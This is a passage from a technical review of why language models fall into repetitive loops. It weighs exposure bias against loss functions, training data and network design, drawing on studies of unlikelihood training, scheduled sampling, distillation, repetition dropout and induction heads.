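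| Token-level | Human | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level | The model's own | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| (Human text) | – | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level penalty's larger gain may not come from training on the model's own prefixes, because the two penalties also differ in what they discourage. The token-level penalty applies to every earlier word, including "the" and "of", while the sequence-level penalty applies only to repeated four-word sequences, which are exactly what the evaluation counts.

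As a control, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the generated tokens, whether or not these repeated anything. Greedy repetition on the validation set fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% under the targeted penalty. One likely reason is that the penalty pushes down a token's raw score in proportion to its probability, so even a random penalty acts most strongly on tokens with high probability, and a model in a loop gives its repeated tokens very high probability. Penalising 90% of the tokens did not help greedy decoding.

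They repeated the experiment on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, and the results include a detail that the paper does not discuss.

| Version of GPT-2 | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Top choices after human prefixes that repeat a recent token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 50.6% | 58.9% | 20.75 |
| Fine-tuned with the likelihood loss | 46.0% | 61.2% | 15.82 |
| Fine-tuned with sequence-level unlikelihood | 4.2% | 61.3% | 18.49 |
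| Human text | 0.5% | 40.7% | – |

Repetition in the greedy text fell more than tenfold, yet after human prefixes the model chose a recent token as often as before. The fine-tuning evidently changed how the model continues its own text, but not its tendency to repeat after human text. This fits the exposure bias hypothesis, in which loops depend on how a model handles its own prefixes, better than the idea that loops merely extend a bias present from the first token. It does not prove the hypothesis, because the training penalized repetition directly. The fine-tuning also reduced accuracy somewhat. The paper describes language modelling quality as maintained, which is true relative to the released GPT-2, but ordinary fine-tuning reached a clearly better perplexity.

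Crowdworkers preferred text from the model with both penalties to text from the ordinary model in 82% of pairs when both models used beam search. They preferred text from the model with only the token-level penalty in 57% of pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. The original human text still beat the best model's text in 64% of pairs.

A reward can replace the penalty. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) had GPT-2 write continuations by greedy decoding and scored each one as one minus its share of repeated four-token sequences. Reinforcement learning then raised the probability of continuations that scored above average and lowered that of the rest. On the small GPT-2, the share of repeated sequences was 5.6% with sequence-level unlikelihood alone, 3.2% with the reward alone, and between 0.5% and 0.9% with both. Perplexity stayed between 19.2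 and 19.5. As with the sequence-level penalty, the method changed both the prefixes and the loss, and it directly rewarded the absence of repetition, the failure whose cause is in dispute.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which changes only the prefixes used in training. At each position, the network receives the true previous token with probability ε and otherwise a token it predicted itself. The target still comes from the human text.

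Training begins with ε near 1, because an untrained model's predictions are random, and then lowers it. One of their schedules is ε = k/(k + exp(i/k)), where i counts the updates and k sets how fast ε falls. With k = 1,000, ε starts at 0.999 and falls to one half after about 6,900 updates.

The method improved image captions and sentence parsing, and it contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. The most telling result for exposure bias came from another model, which Bengio and colleagues always fed its own predictions during training, so that its training prefixes matched those in use. If the mismatch between training and use were the whole problem, this model should have done best. Its CIDEr score was 49.7, against 89.5 for ordinary training, and its parsing outputs were often not valid trees. Making the random choice once per sentence instead of once per token worked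 just as badly.

Bengio and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from one's own bad predictions. Huszár gives a deeper reason, which is that the human target often doesn't follow from the token that the model chose. He wrote the objective of scheduled sampling as a sum of KL divergences and asked which model minimises it. If the model has learned the first word of a two-word text correctly, the best probability for the second word is

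ε × P(second word | first word) + (1 − ε) × P(second word)

In this formula, P stands for the true probabilities. At ε = 1 the answer is correct. At ε = 0.9, a model of the two texts "New York" and "Los Angeles" should follow "Los" with "York" 5% of the time, and at ε = 0 it should ignore the first word entirely. For longer texts, a recurrent network would then do best by counting positions and ignoring what the prefix contains, which would make it robust to its own mistakes.

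Huszár therefore calls scheduled sampling inconsistent, meaning it would not recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. He speculates that it won the competition because training stopped before the model reached this optimum. Token-level unlikelihood is inconsistent by the same standard, since its optimum in the example with A and B is one third instead of one half.

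#### Scheduled sampling on GPT-2

Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty (2023), in *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation*, tested whether their method, DySI, makes a pretrained model less prone to repetition. They fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 with teacher forcing, scheduled sampling and DySI, and got perplexities of 13.4, 14.3 and 13.9 respectively.

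Transformers train on all positions of a text in parallel, so most implementations of scheduled sampling for them first compute the model's predictions from the true text, then replace some of the true tokens with those predictions. Each replacement is therefore the model's choice after a human-written prefix. The model never trains on a text in which one of its own errors has led to another, so this method reproduces exposure bias only weakly.

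Lin and colleagues took the first 50 words of Wikipedia paragraphs, repeated the last word up to ten times, and let each model continue by nucleus sampling. A prompt might read "By 2012, she was was was was". Models trained with teacher forcing or scheduled sampling wrote more repetitive continuations the more often the word was repeated. The DySI model's continuations were far less repetitive, both in this test and when the prompt repeated longer phrases.

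DySI also replaces some tokens in the text with the model's own predictions. It chooses the positions at random, and their number depends on how accurate the model is. It then adds an imitation loss, the KL divergence between the model's predictions after the true prefix and after the altered one. This trains the model to continue as if the tokens had not been replaced.

The paper comes close to separating the effects of the two changes on one measure, toxicity. Lin and colleagues gave each model 203 prompts that tend to provoke offensive text and scored the continuations with an automatic rater.

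| Training | Prefixes | Loss | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Human | Likelihood | 0.358 |
| DySI without the imitation loss | Mixed | Likelihood | 0.356 |
| DySI | Mixed | Likelihood plus imitation | 0.286 |

Changing only the prefixes made no difference here, but changing the loss as well did. The fourth case, human prefixes with the imitation loss, cannot exist, because the loss would compare the model's predictions with themselves and always be zero. The benefit therefore comes from the two changes together. Toxicity is also a different failure from looping, and Lin and colleagues did not test greedy decoding.

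Researchers still pursue this idea. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* recommends task-level scheduled sampling, a 2025 variant by Hasan and colleagues in which the model has to rationalise its own predictions.

#### When the model's own prefixes do more harm

Hu and Ji (2026) found in *S²LMR* that teacher forcing worked better than training on predicted prefixes. They studied multi-step retrieval, in which a program searches a long document for several passages that together answer a question. Each step depends on the question and the passages already retrieved, so those passages serve as a prefix.

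Beam Retriever, an earlier system, trains its later steps on passages that the model itself selected. Hu and Ji trained one model this way and a matched one on the correct earlier passages, then tested both on 100 questions with 400,000 candidate passages each. The correct passage scored below a wrong one in 12 cases for the model trained on its own picks and in 4 for the matched model. The sample is small, but the difference grew with the number of candidates. When the pool grew from 100 to 400,000 passages, the rate at which the model trained on its own picks found all the right passages fell from 99.4% to 88.0%. Its first-step failure rate rose from 0.4% to 10%, while the matched model's stayed below 3%.

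The mismatch between training and use cannot explain the failures at the first step, because no earlier picks exist at that point and both models receive the same input. The noisy prefixes must have damaged what the model learned in general. Hu and Ji attribute this to wrong early picks, which leave the later steps learning from an incorrect history. Their explanation is close to Huszár's objection. Retrieval differs from text generation and has no equivalent of a repetitive loop, but the study shows that removing the mismatch can do more harm than the mismatch itself when the targets don't fit the new prefixes.

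### Training on artificial repetition

*Learning to Break the Loop* takes its training prefixes neither from natural text nor from the model. Its method, DITTO, picks a sentence from the training corpus and repeats it until it fills the model's maximum input of 1,536 tokens. The loss for a token in the n-th copy is

loss = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ × pₙ₋₁|)

where pₙ is the token's probability in that copy and pₙ₋₁ its probability in the copy before, which the update treats as fixed. The loss is zero when each copy is exactly λ times as probable as the last. If a token has a probability of 0.8 in the second copy and λ is 0.5, the targets for the next three copies are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. This reverses the self-reinforcing effect. Half of the updates use this loss and half use the likelihood loss on ordinary text.

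According to the paper, DITTO greatly reduced repetition in a 16-layer Transformer without raising perplexity, and improved the quality of text from top-k and nucleus sampling. The result supports a broad version of the exposure bias hypothesis, in which loops persist because training never covered repetitive prefixes, whether or not the model wrote them. But this loss also penalises repetition directly. A cleaner test would have trained the model with the ordinary likelihood loss on the same repeated sentences, followed by what a person would write next.

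### Targets from a teacher

In on-policy distillation the targets fit the student's own prefixes, because a teacher supplies them, and students trained this way accumulate less error. The usual methods nevertheless change the loss too. *Backtracking When It Strays* sets out the two standard objectives, here in words:

- Off-policy distillation minimises KL(teacher‖student), averaged over prefixes that the teacher wrote.
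- On-policy distillation minimises KL(student‖teacher), averaged over prefixes that the student wrote.

The order of the two distributions matters a great deal. Suppose that after "I took a" the teacher gives 0.5 to "walk", 0.499 to "break" and 0.001 to "xylophone", and compare two students:

| Student's probabilities for "walk", "break", "xylophone" | KL(teacher‖student) | KL(student‖teacher) |
|---|---|---|
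| 0.989, 0.010, 0.001 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.400, 0.400, 0.200 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

The student that writes nonsense a fifth of the time scores better on the off-policy objective, and the one that hardly ever writes "break" scores better on the on-policy objective. The prefix is the same in both columns, so exposure bias does not cause this difference.

Huszár argued that a generator should minimise KL(Q‖P), where Q is the model and P is human writing, but regretted that nobody can compute it because P is unknown. By the chain rule, this divergence over whole texts equals the sum of the next-token divergences over prefixes that the model itself writes. On-policy distillation therefore minimises Huszár's preferred objective, with the teacher in place of human writers. Its success would support his explanation, that the likelihood loss is the wrong one, as much as it would support exposure bias.

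#### Can the teacher judge the student's text?

*Backtracking When It Strays* argues that on-policy distillation brings a "reversed exposure bias". The teacher must predict tokens after text it would not have written, and if the student's reasoning is badly flawed, the teacher's guidance may turn into noise. The evidence comes from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and two teachers, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model. On text the student had written, the student was consistently more confident of each token than the teacher was. As the texts got longer, the teacher's predictions after student text also diverged further from its predictions after its own text.

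Neither observation is strong evidence of a bias. If tokens come from the student's distribution, the student's average log-probability for them exceeds the teacher's by KL(student‖teacher), which is positive for any two models that differ. Even a perfect teacher would make different predictions after two different texts, because the likely next words differ. A better test would score the teacher's guidance against known correct continuations.

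The worry is still reasonable. It is the same weakness that affects any oracle scoring text unlike its own, with the added problem that here the student learns from the scores. The remedy in the paper, MOTAB, works on one reasoning step at a time:

1. The student writes a step, and the teacher computes how probable it finds that step.
2. If the probability is above a threshold, the student continues. The threshold is lower where the teacher itself is unsure, since several continuations may then be good.
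3. If it is below the threshold, the program goes back through the text to the step where the probability fell most sharply, and the teacher writes a correct continuation from just before it.
4. The training text keeps the student's mistake and attaches the teacher's correction after it, so that the student has an example of recovery.

MOTAB raised performance on reasoning tasks by about 3% on average. Its training texts contain the student model's own errors followed by a recovery, examples that teacher forcing doesn't provide. But they also contain new correct solutions written by a stronger model, and those could improve performance by themselves.

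Another result from 2026 suggests that a student does not need to train on its own text. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* keeps the teacher's prefixes and changes only the labels, mixing the teacher's full probabilities with the single token it wrote. The paper calls a position a "bridge" if one token is right and a mistake ruins what follows, as with a plus sign in a derivation. It calls a position a "garden" if many tokens would work, as with a choice between "excellent" and "great". The single token concentrates the student's probability at bridges, while the full probabilities preserve variety at gardens.

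Across seven pairs of teacher and student, methods that mix the labels outperformed on-policy distillation and needed 9.7 times fewer resources to train. They did better because the student made less extra error on its own prefixes. The paper notes that the two kinds of label would lead to the same result with unlimited data and a large enough student. The advantage must therefore come from how an imperfect student uses its limited capacity.

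### Crossing the two changes

Sorting the remedies by what they change shows why none of them identifies the cause.

| | Likelihood loss, or its equivalent | Changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human or teacher prefixes | Ordinary teacher forcing | Token-level unlikelihood, contrastive token loss, mixed labels |
| Prefixes with the model's own text | Scheduled sampling, but with targets that do not fit | Sequence-level unlikelihood, rewards for not repeating, on-policy distillation with the KL divergence reversed |

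The weak cell is the lower left one. It requires a model that trains on its own text with the ordinary loss and correct targets, and human text cannot supply those targets. An oracle can, which makes a crossed design possible:

1. Make four copies of one model.
2. Train two copies on human prefixes and two on prefixes that they write themselves, using the decoding rule of the final test and writing fresh text as the model changes.
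3. In each pair, give one copy the loss KL(oracle‖model), which matches the likelihood loss up to a constant, and add a penalty for repeats to the other.
4. Let the oracle supply the targets for all four, so that a change of prefix does not also change the kind of target.
5. After equal numbers of updates, let all four continue the same human prompts by greedy decoding and count the loops.

The invented figures below show the share of texts that might loop under different explanations.

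| What matters | Human prefixes, ordinary loss | Human prefixes, changed loss | Own prefixes, ordinary loss | Own prefixes, changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 40% | 38% | 8% | 7% |
| Loss | 40% | 8% | 38% | 7% |
| Each separately | 40% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Only the combination | 40% | 38% | 37% | 5% |

The last column, which covers the experiments researchers have run most often, is nearly the same in every row. The third column distinguishes the explanations best. If loops became rare there, the source of the prefixes would matter even with the ordinary loss, which is the central claim of the exposure bias hypothesis.

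In this design, the oracle might continue the student's loops and assign them high probability, which would make the own-prefix copies look worse than they should. A small artificial language with known rules would remove that risk, but it would be less like English. The repetition penalty could also reduce loops by damaging the model in other ways, as the short-text perplexity of the contrastive loss suggests, so the copies need to be compared at similar perplexity.

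Starting from a released GPT-2 would limit the conclusion further. GPT-2 has already learned from about 8 million documents by teacher forcing, so a few thousand updates on its own text would show whether this training stops loops, but not whether the lack of it caused them. To test that, researchers would have to train all four copies from scratch, probably at a small scale, and introduce the models' own text once they can write recognisable sentences.

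It would be worth training another pair of copies on unusual prefixes that the model did not generate, such as shuffled passages or DITTO's repeated sentences, again with targets from the oracle. If these copies looped as rarely as the ones trained on their own text, the benefit would come from variety in the prefixes, and ordinary generalisation would explain it as well as exposure bias does.

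## Changing the training data and comparing networks

Researchers can change a model's training text while keeping teacher forcing, the likelihood loss and greedy decoding the same. Human and model prefixes differ whatever the text contains, so if changing the text makes loops common or rare, exposure bias can't be the whole explanation. The same reasoning applies when networks trained on the same text behave differently.

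### Sorting text by how much it repeats

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) measured repetition as the share of adjacent word pairs that duplicate an earlier pair in the same text. "The cat saw the cat" has four pairs, and the last repeats the first, so its score is 25%.

They took five datasets: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal texts, medical papers and scientific preprints. They sorted the training passages in each dataset by this score and divided them into six portions of equal word count. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on each portion, 30 models in all, and had each model continue human-written openings by greedy decoding. Within each dataset, the models trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitive text.

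Sorting changes more than repetition, though, because the most repetitive sixth of Wikipedia probably also differs from the rest in subject and style. The datasets differ from each other in other ways too, so models trained on equally repetitive text from two sources could repeat themselves at different rates.

The models also repeated far more than human text does, which matters more for the dispute. Human Wikipedia text repeats 3.6% of its word pairs, while a GPT-2 trained on all of Wikitext-103 repeated 47.1% under greedy decoding, about 13 times the human rate. A model that had learned the distribution perfectly would repeat 3.6% under ancestral sampling. The data can therefore explain why some models repeat more than others, but something else must increase the repetition beyond the human rate. The decoding rule, ordinary learning error and exposure bias are all candidates.

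In OPT, a family of open models, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, then levelled off. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a great deal.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three sets of instructions and answers, and tested it on Wikipedia text.

| Fine-tuning data | Repeated pairs in the data | Repeated pairs in greedy output |
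|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca mixed with Wikipedia sentences | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia sentences in the same format | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Instruction tuning by itself evidently doesn't stop repetition. The comparison is loose, because Alpaca consists of questions and answers and Wikipedia doesn't, so the two differ in more than repetition. Pipis and colleagues accept the link between data and output, and add that severe looping has returned with reasoning models. They suggest that these models loop more easily because their training data is full of backtracking and second thoughts.

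### Hiding repeated words during training

Li and colleagues devised repetition dropout to vary repetition without changing the text. During training, a program finds every word pair that occurs more than once in a passage. For each pair, it stops the model from attending to any of the copies with probability 0.6, choosing separately for each layer. The model still has to predict every word, but often without attending to the repeated ones. The dropout is turned off when the model generates text.

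As a control, they hid the same number of tokens at random.

| Training | Wikipedia | Legal texts | Web pages | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% | 23.5 |
| Repeated tokens hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% | – |

The middle columns give the share of repeated word pairs in greedy output. Hiding repeated tokens reduced repetition far more than hiding random ones, though both used the same loss and human-written text. So neither the likelihood loss nor teacher forcing is enough to produce the usual amount of repetition.

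The method raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 29%, and a higher dropout rate reduced repetition further but also raised perplexity. To find out why, Li and colleagues classified 300 repeated pairs by hand. Almost half served grammar, about a quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of", and about a quarter concerned the subject of the article, such as "H. gammarus" in an article on the lobster *Homarus gammarus*. When they hid the earlier mentions from an ordinary GPT-2, only the subject words became noticeably harder to predict. Copying therefore helps a model predict names and topics, and the likelihood loss rewards a model for learning it.

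Repetition dropout changes the network's access to the training text, which is identical in all three conditions. Li and colleagues present the method as a way to control how much repetition a model learns from. The result fits just as well with the view that loops come from a copying mechanism in the network, which repetition dropout prevents from becoming too strong.

### High-inflow words

An older explanation also starts from the data. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) attribute repetition to words that are likely to follow many other words. Such words have high inflow, which is the sum, over all words that can come before a word, of the probability that it comes next.

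Take a tiny language in which "the" leads to "army" with probability 0.4, "end" with 0.3 and "part" with 0.3. "Of" comes next after these nouns with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so its inflow is 2.1. After "of", the next word is "the" half the time. A text that has just reached "of" will be back there three words later with probability

0.5 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.35

If "of" followed each noun only 20% of the time, its inflow would be 0.6 and the chance of returning would be 0.10. Greedy decoding makes the return certain in the first case, producing the text "of the army of the army of the army".

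Fu and colleagues prove upper bounds on repetition for a Markov model, in which each word depends only on the one before it. One bound rises with inflow. However such a model was trained, greedy decoding must eventually loop unless the text ends, because it always follows a given word with the same next word, so once any word recurs, everything after it recurs too.

The result is extended to general models by treating them as Markov models with small random deviations that average out to zero. This describes GPT-2 in a loop poorly, because there the deviations depend on the whole prefix and all make repetition more likely.

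One remedy merges word pairs with a high transition probability into single tokens, so that "involved in" becomes one word. On Wikitext-103, at sampling temperatures chosen to bring the output's perplexity close to that of human text, the merged vocabulary gave a repetition score of 0.156, compared with 0.195 for nucleus sampling and 0.733 for greedy decoding. Human raters scored the merged version and nucleus sampling almost equally on repetition, at 3.40 and 3.38, but preferred the merged version's overall quality, at 3.80 against 3.65. A sample chosen to show the method's success contains four nearly identical sentences about a battalion in "Operation Iraqi Freedom", all wrongly dated 1971.

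### Do the rival explanations reduce to the data?

Li and colleagues argue that the explanations based on high-inflow words, the loss and self-reinforcement are all versions of their own. They say every successful remedy works by penalising repetition in the training data. They tested this by applying earlier methods either to the repeated words only or to an equal number of randomly chosen words. One method, ScaleGrad, alters the training updates so that the model favours tokens that haven't yet appeared in the text.

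| Method | Words it acts on | Share of training words | Repeated pairs in greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | – | 47.1% |
| Merging high-inflow pairs | All such pairs | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| Merging high-inflow pairs | Only those that repeat | 8.1% | 43.6% |
| Merging high-inflow pairs | Random ones | 8.1% | 52.4% |
| ScaleGrad | All earlier words | 100% | 12.5% |
| ScaleGrad | Only those that repeat | 19.0% | 17.5% |
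| ScaleGrad | Random ones | 19.0% | 23.0% |

The results support the argument for high-inflow words. Merging only the repeated pairs did nearly as well as merging all the pairs, and merging random pairs made repetition worse. But the full method lowered repetition by only about five percentage points for these words, so there was little improvement to explain.

The evidence about the loss is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. ScaleGrad reduced repetition by 34.6 points when applied to all earlier words and by 24.1 points, or 70% as much, when applied to random words. Applying it only to repeated words gave 85% of the 34.6-point reduction. Repeated words matter more than others, but penalising words that mostly did not repeat gave most of the benefit.

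They did not run this kind of test for self-reinforcement. They argue that words about an article's subject are usually more probable the second time they appear, even in human text, and that models trained with repetition dropout don't fall into endless loops. They also tried DITTO, the method from *Learning to Break the Loop* that trains on artificially repeated sentences, but it only lowered repetition from 47.1% to 44.2%. *Learning to Break the Loop* had reported a large reduction, and the two results are hard to reconcile without knowing how closely the set-ups match.

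Even if every remedy turned out to penalise repetition, that would not show what causes loops, because such a penalty, like unlikelihood training, reduces them whatever their cause.

### Models learn to repeat before they learn anything else

Guan and Huang, in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, think that a model exaggerates the repetition in its data because repetition is the easiest pattern to learn. They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on only 1,000 Wikipedia passages so that they could follow it until it overfit. Throughout training, they recorded its most probable next token after human-written prefixes.

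Early in training, the model's top choice was a word already in the prefix at about 90% of positions, after both human and generated prefixes. It learned to predict new words later in training. The loss on held-out text was lowest after about 1,500 updates, when researchers would normally stop, but the model still chose repeated words much more often than people do. Further training brought its repetition closer to the human level, but by then it had overfitted and its continuations no longer made much sense.

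Even a perfect model's top choice would repeat too often, but that can't explain the change during training, because the comparison stayed the same throughout. The early preference for repetition is an ordinary learning error that appears after human-written prefixes, so exposure bias isn't needed to explain it. The released GPT-2 underfits its training data, so it may have kept some of this error, though a model trained on 1,000 passages is only a rough proxy for GPT-2.

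Their remedy is to add the scores of a half-trained copy of the model to the new model's scores during training, at positions where the copy wrongly predicts a repeat. The copy's scores already favour repetition, so the new model has to learn scores that counteract them. In greedy text, the share of tokens that repeat one of the previous 16 fell from 41% to 23%, compared with 17% in human text, but loops still occurred.

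A second experiment changes the data far more drastically than sorting does. Guan and Huang built three training sets of 20,000 examples each from Wikitext-103, trained a GPT-2 from scratch on each, and counted how often each model's greedy continuations got stuck repeating text.

| Training examples | Continuations that looped |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 60.4% |
| 30 unrelated sentences | 96.0% |
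| 30 unrelated sentences, with almost no words shared between neighbours | 1.7% |

The last two rows make the best comparison because both sets consist of disconnected sentences and differ mainly in whether nearby sentences share words. In the third set, any five adjacent sentences could share at most one token, usually the full stop. Loops went from nearly universal to nearly absent, while the loss function, the network and teacher forcing stayed the same.

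The third set is odd English, however. Most sentences contain words like "the" or "of", so the selection must have favoured unusual sentences, and the model may have learned less about ordinary prose. Guan and Huang favour a slightly different explanation, that a model loops because it rarely learns non-repetitive patterns that extend beyond a sentence. They found that GPT-2 used about 160 tokens of context to predict repeated words but only about 50 to predict new ones. They offer no theory of how this leads to loops.

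### How repetition builds copying circuits

The data and network explanations overlap, because repetition in the training text seems to teach Transformers to copy. The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, if "Frank Headlam" appeared earlier, an induction head makes "Headlam" more likely after the next "Frank". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that single-layer Transformers don't have induction heads.

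Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained two-layer GPT-2 models of 50 million parameters to find out which data produce induction heads. They varied how often a token recurs in a text (A B … A) and how often the token that followed it the first time follows it again (A B … A B). Across 60 models, induction heads formed only when the two rates were high enough in combination. According to the curve they fitted, B has to follow about 37% of the time for the heads to form if 10% of tokens complete an A B … A pattern, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do.

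These are ordinary repeats of word pairs in text that has no loops. The study measures whether the heads form, but not whether the models loop.

Repeating whole documents has the opposite effect on copying. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small share that they repeated many times. They measured how well each model predicted 11 consecutive copies of the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. With 3% repeated data and the most harmful number of repeats, models predicted the copies as badly as models a third of their size. Their general performance fell by no more than the equivalent of a 15% cut in size. In the worst cases, further copies of the paragraph did not improve the model's predictions at all. The researchers suggest that memorising the repeated documents uses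 up capacity and damages the induction heads.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, confirmed with newer models that the harm to general performance peaks at an intermediate number of repeats. At the worst point, a 344-million-parameter model did only as well as one trained without repeats with 67% of the computing power. They did not study loops.

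The effect of repetition in the training data therefore depends on its type. Repeats within a passage, which Li and colleagues measured, encourage copying, whereas duplicate documents weaken it. Duplicates might even make loops rarer, but neither study of them tested that.

It is also unclear how much of the looping comes from copying circuits. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, searched four open models for neurons that become more active once a text starts to repeat. Switching these neurons off at the onset removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% at the best settings. In Gemma, some of the neurons were in the same layers as the induction heads, but in Pythia and Llama the layers did not match well. Mahaut and Franzon's finding that nearly all heads contribute a little to loops after natural text also suggests that induction heads are not the only source. Wang, Yin and colleagues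 (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, made the most direct claim, that induction heads drive loops by crowding out the other heads, but one of them withdrew the paper in December 2025.

### Same corpus, different networks

If training data alone determined behavior, networks trained on the same text would behave alike. Vera Zúñiga's September 2026 census offers a test. It followed the greedy choices of 17 pretrained models from 96 random starts each, with only two tokens of context. Seven of the models were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. These seven fall into two groups of similar size, and GPT-Neo also comes in larger versions.

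| Model | Parameters | Starts that end on a self-repeating token | Starts that end on the model's most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43% | 43% (line break) |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5% | 46% ("side") |
| RWKV | 169 million | 0% | 47% (line break) |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% | 57% ("The") |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 37% | 41% (line break) |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 4% | 59% (line break) |

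RWKV and Mamba are recurrent, but GPT-Neo is a Transformer from the same laboratory as Pythia, so the split does not separate Transformers from other designs.

In the last column, the larger GPT-Neo reached a line break more often than Pythia did, but did not stay there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines where the text goes and something in the network determines whether it gets stuck, and proposes this as a pattern for others to test. It is not known what in the network is responsible. The two families also differ in tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), training schedule and order of the data, any of which could be the cause.

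In the same census, word frequency seems to be enough to explain the most common endpoints, without the high-inflow explanation. The most common endpoint was among the top 10% of tokens by inflow in 12 of 13 models, but common words tend to have high inflow anyway. When Vera Zúñiga compared each of these endpoints with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the endpoint had the higher inflow in only one model.

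The evidence has serious limits because it comes from a single author and compares finished models without changing their training. As Vera Zúñiga acknowledges, it therefore can't refute an experiment like that of Li and colleagues. Context also matters a great deal. In a companion study, nine tokens of preceding text were enough to change a model's classification. The only available test of the training data's effect was a version of Pythia trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. It settled on a self-repeating token in 43% of starts, compared with 46% for the ordinary version of the same size. But it also went through its smaller corpus about one and a half times, which put some of the repetition back into its training data.

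A model can evidently avoid getting stuck on a single token and still get stuck on a sentence, so two-token contexts reveal little about ordinary loops. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026), Vera Zúñiga reports that the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 has no such self-repeating endpoint and went to 11 different places from 24 starts. Yet Welleck and colleagues found that half of the four-word sequences in this model's greedy text were repeats.

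### A training method that never varies

All of these models learned by teacher forcing, so it can't explain why one GPT-2 looped in 96% of its texts and another in 2%, or why Pythia settled on a line break and GPT-Neo moved on. Those differences must come from the data or the network. Teacher forcing may still be necessary for these failures, but comparing only teacher-forced models can't show whether it is.

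The data experiments count against the idea that loops persist because human text contains too few repetitive prefixes. If that were the main problem, models trained on the least repetition should get stuck most easily, but both Li and colleagues and Guan and Huang found the reverse.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that ordinary text teaches a model to copy but not when to stop. Such text contains thousands of small, harmless repeats, but hardly ever a sentence repeated ten times and then a change of subject. A model trained on text without repeats would never learn to copy, and so would rarely start a loop. On this view, the training data teach the model to start repeating, and the lack of training prefixes in which a long loop ends keeps the repetition going. None of these experiments rules out this explanation, but it gives the prefixes a much smaller role than the original hypothesis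 did, because the first repeat no longer depends on the model's own mistakes.
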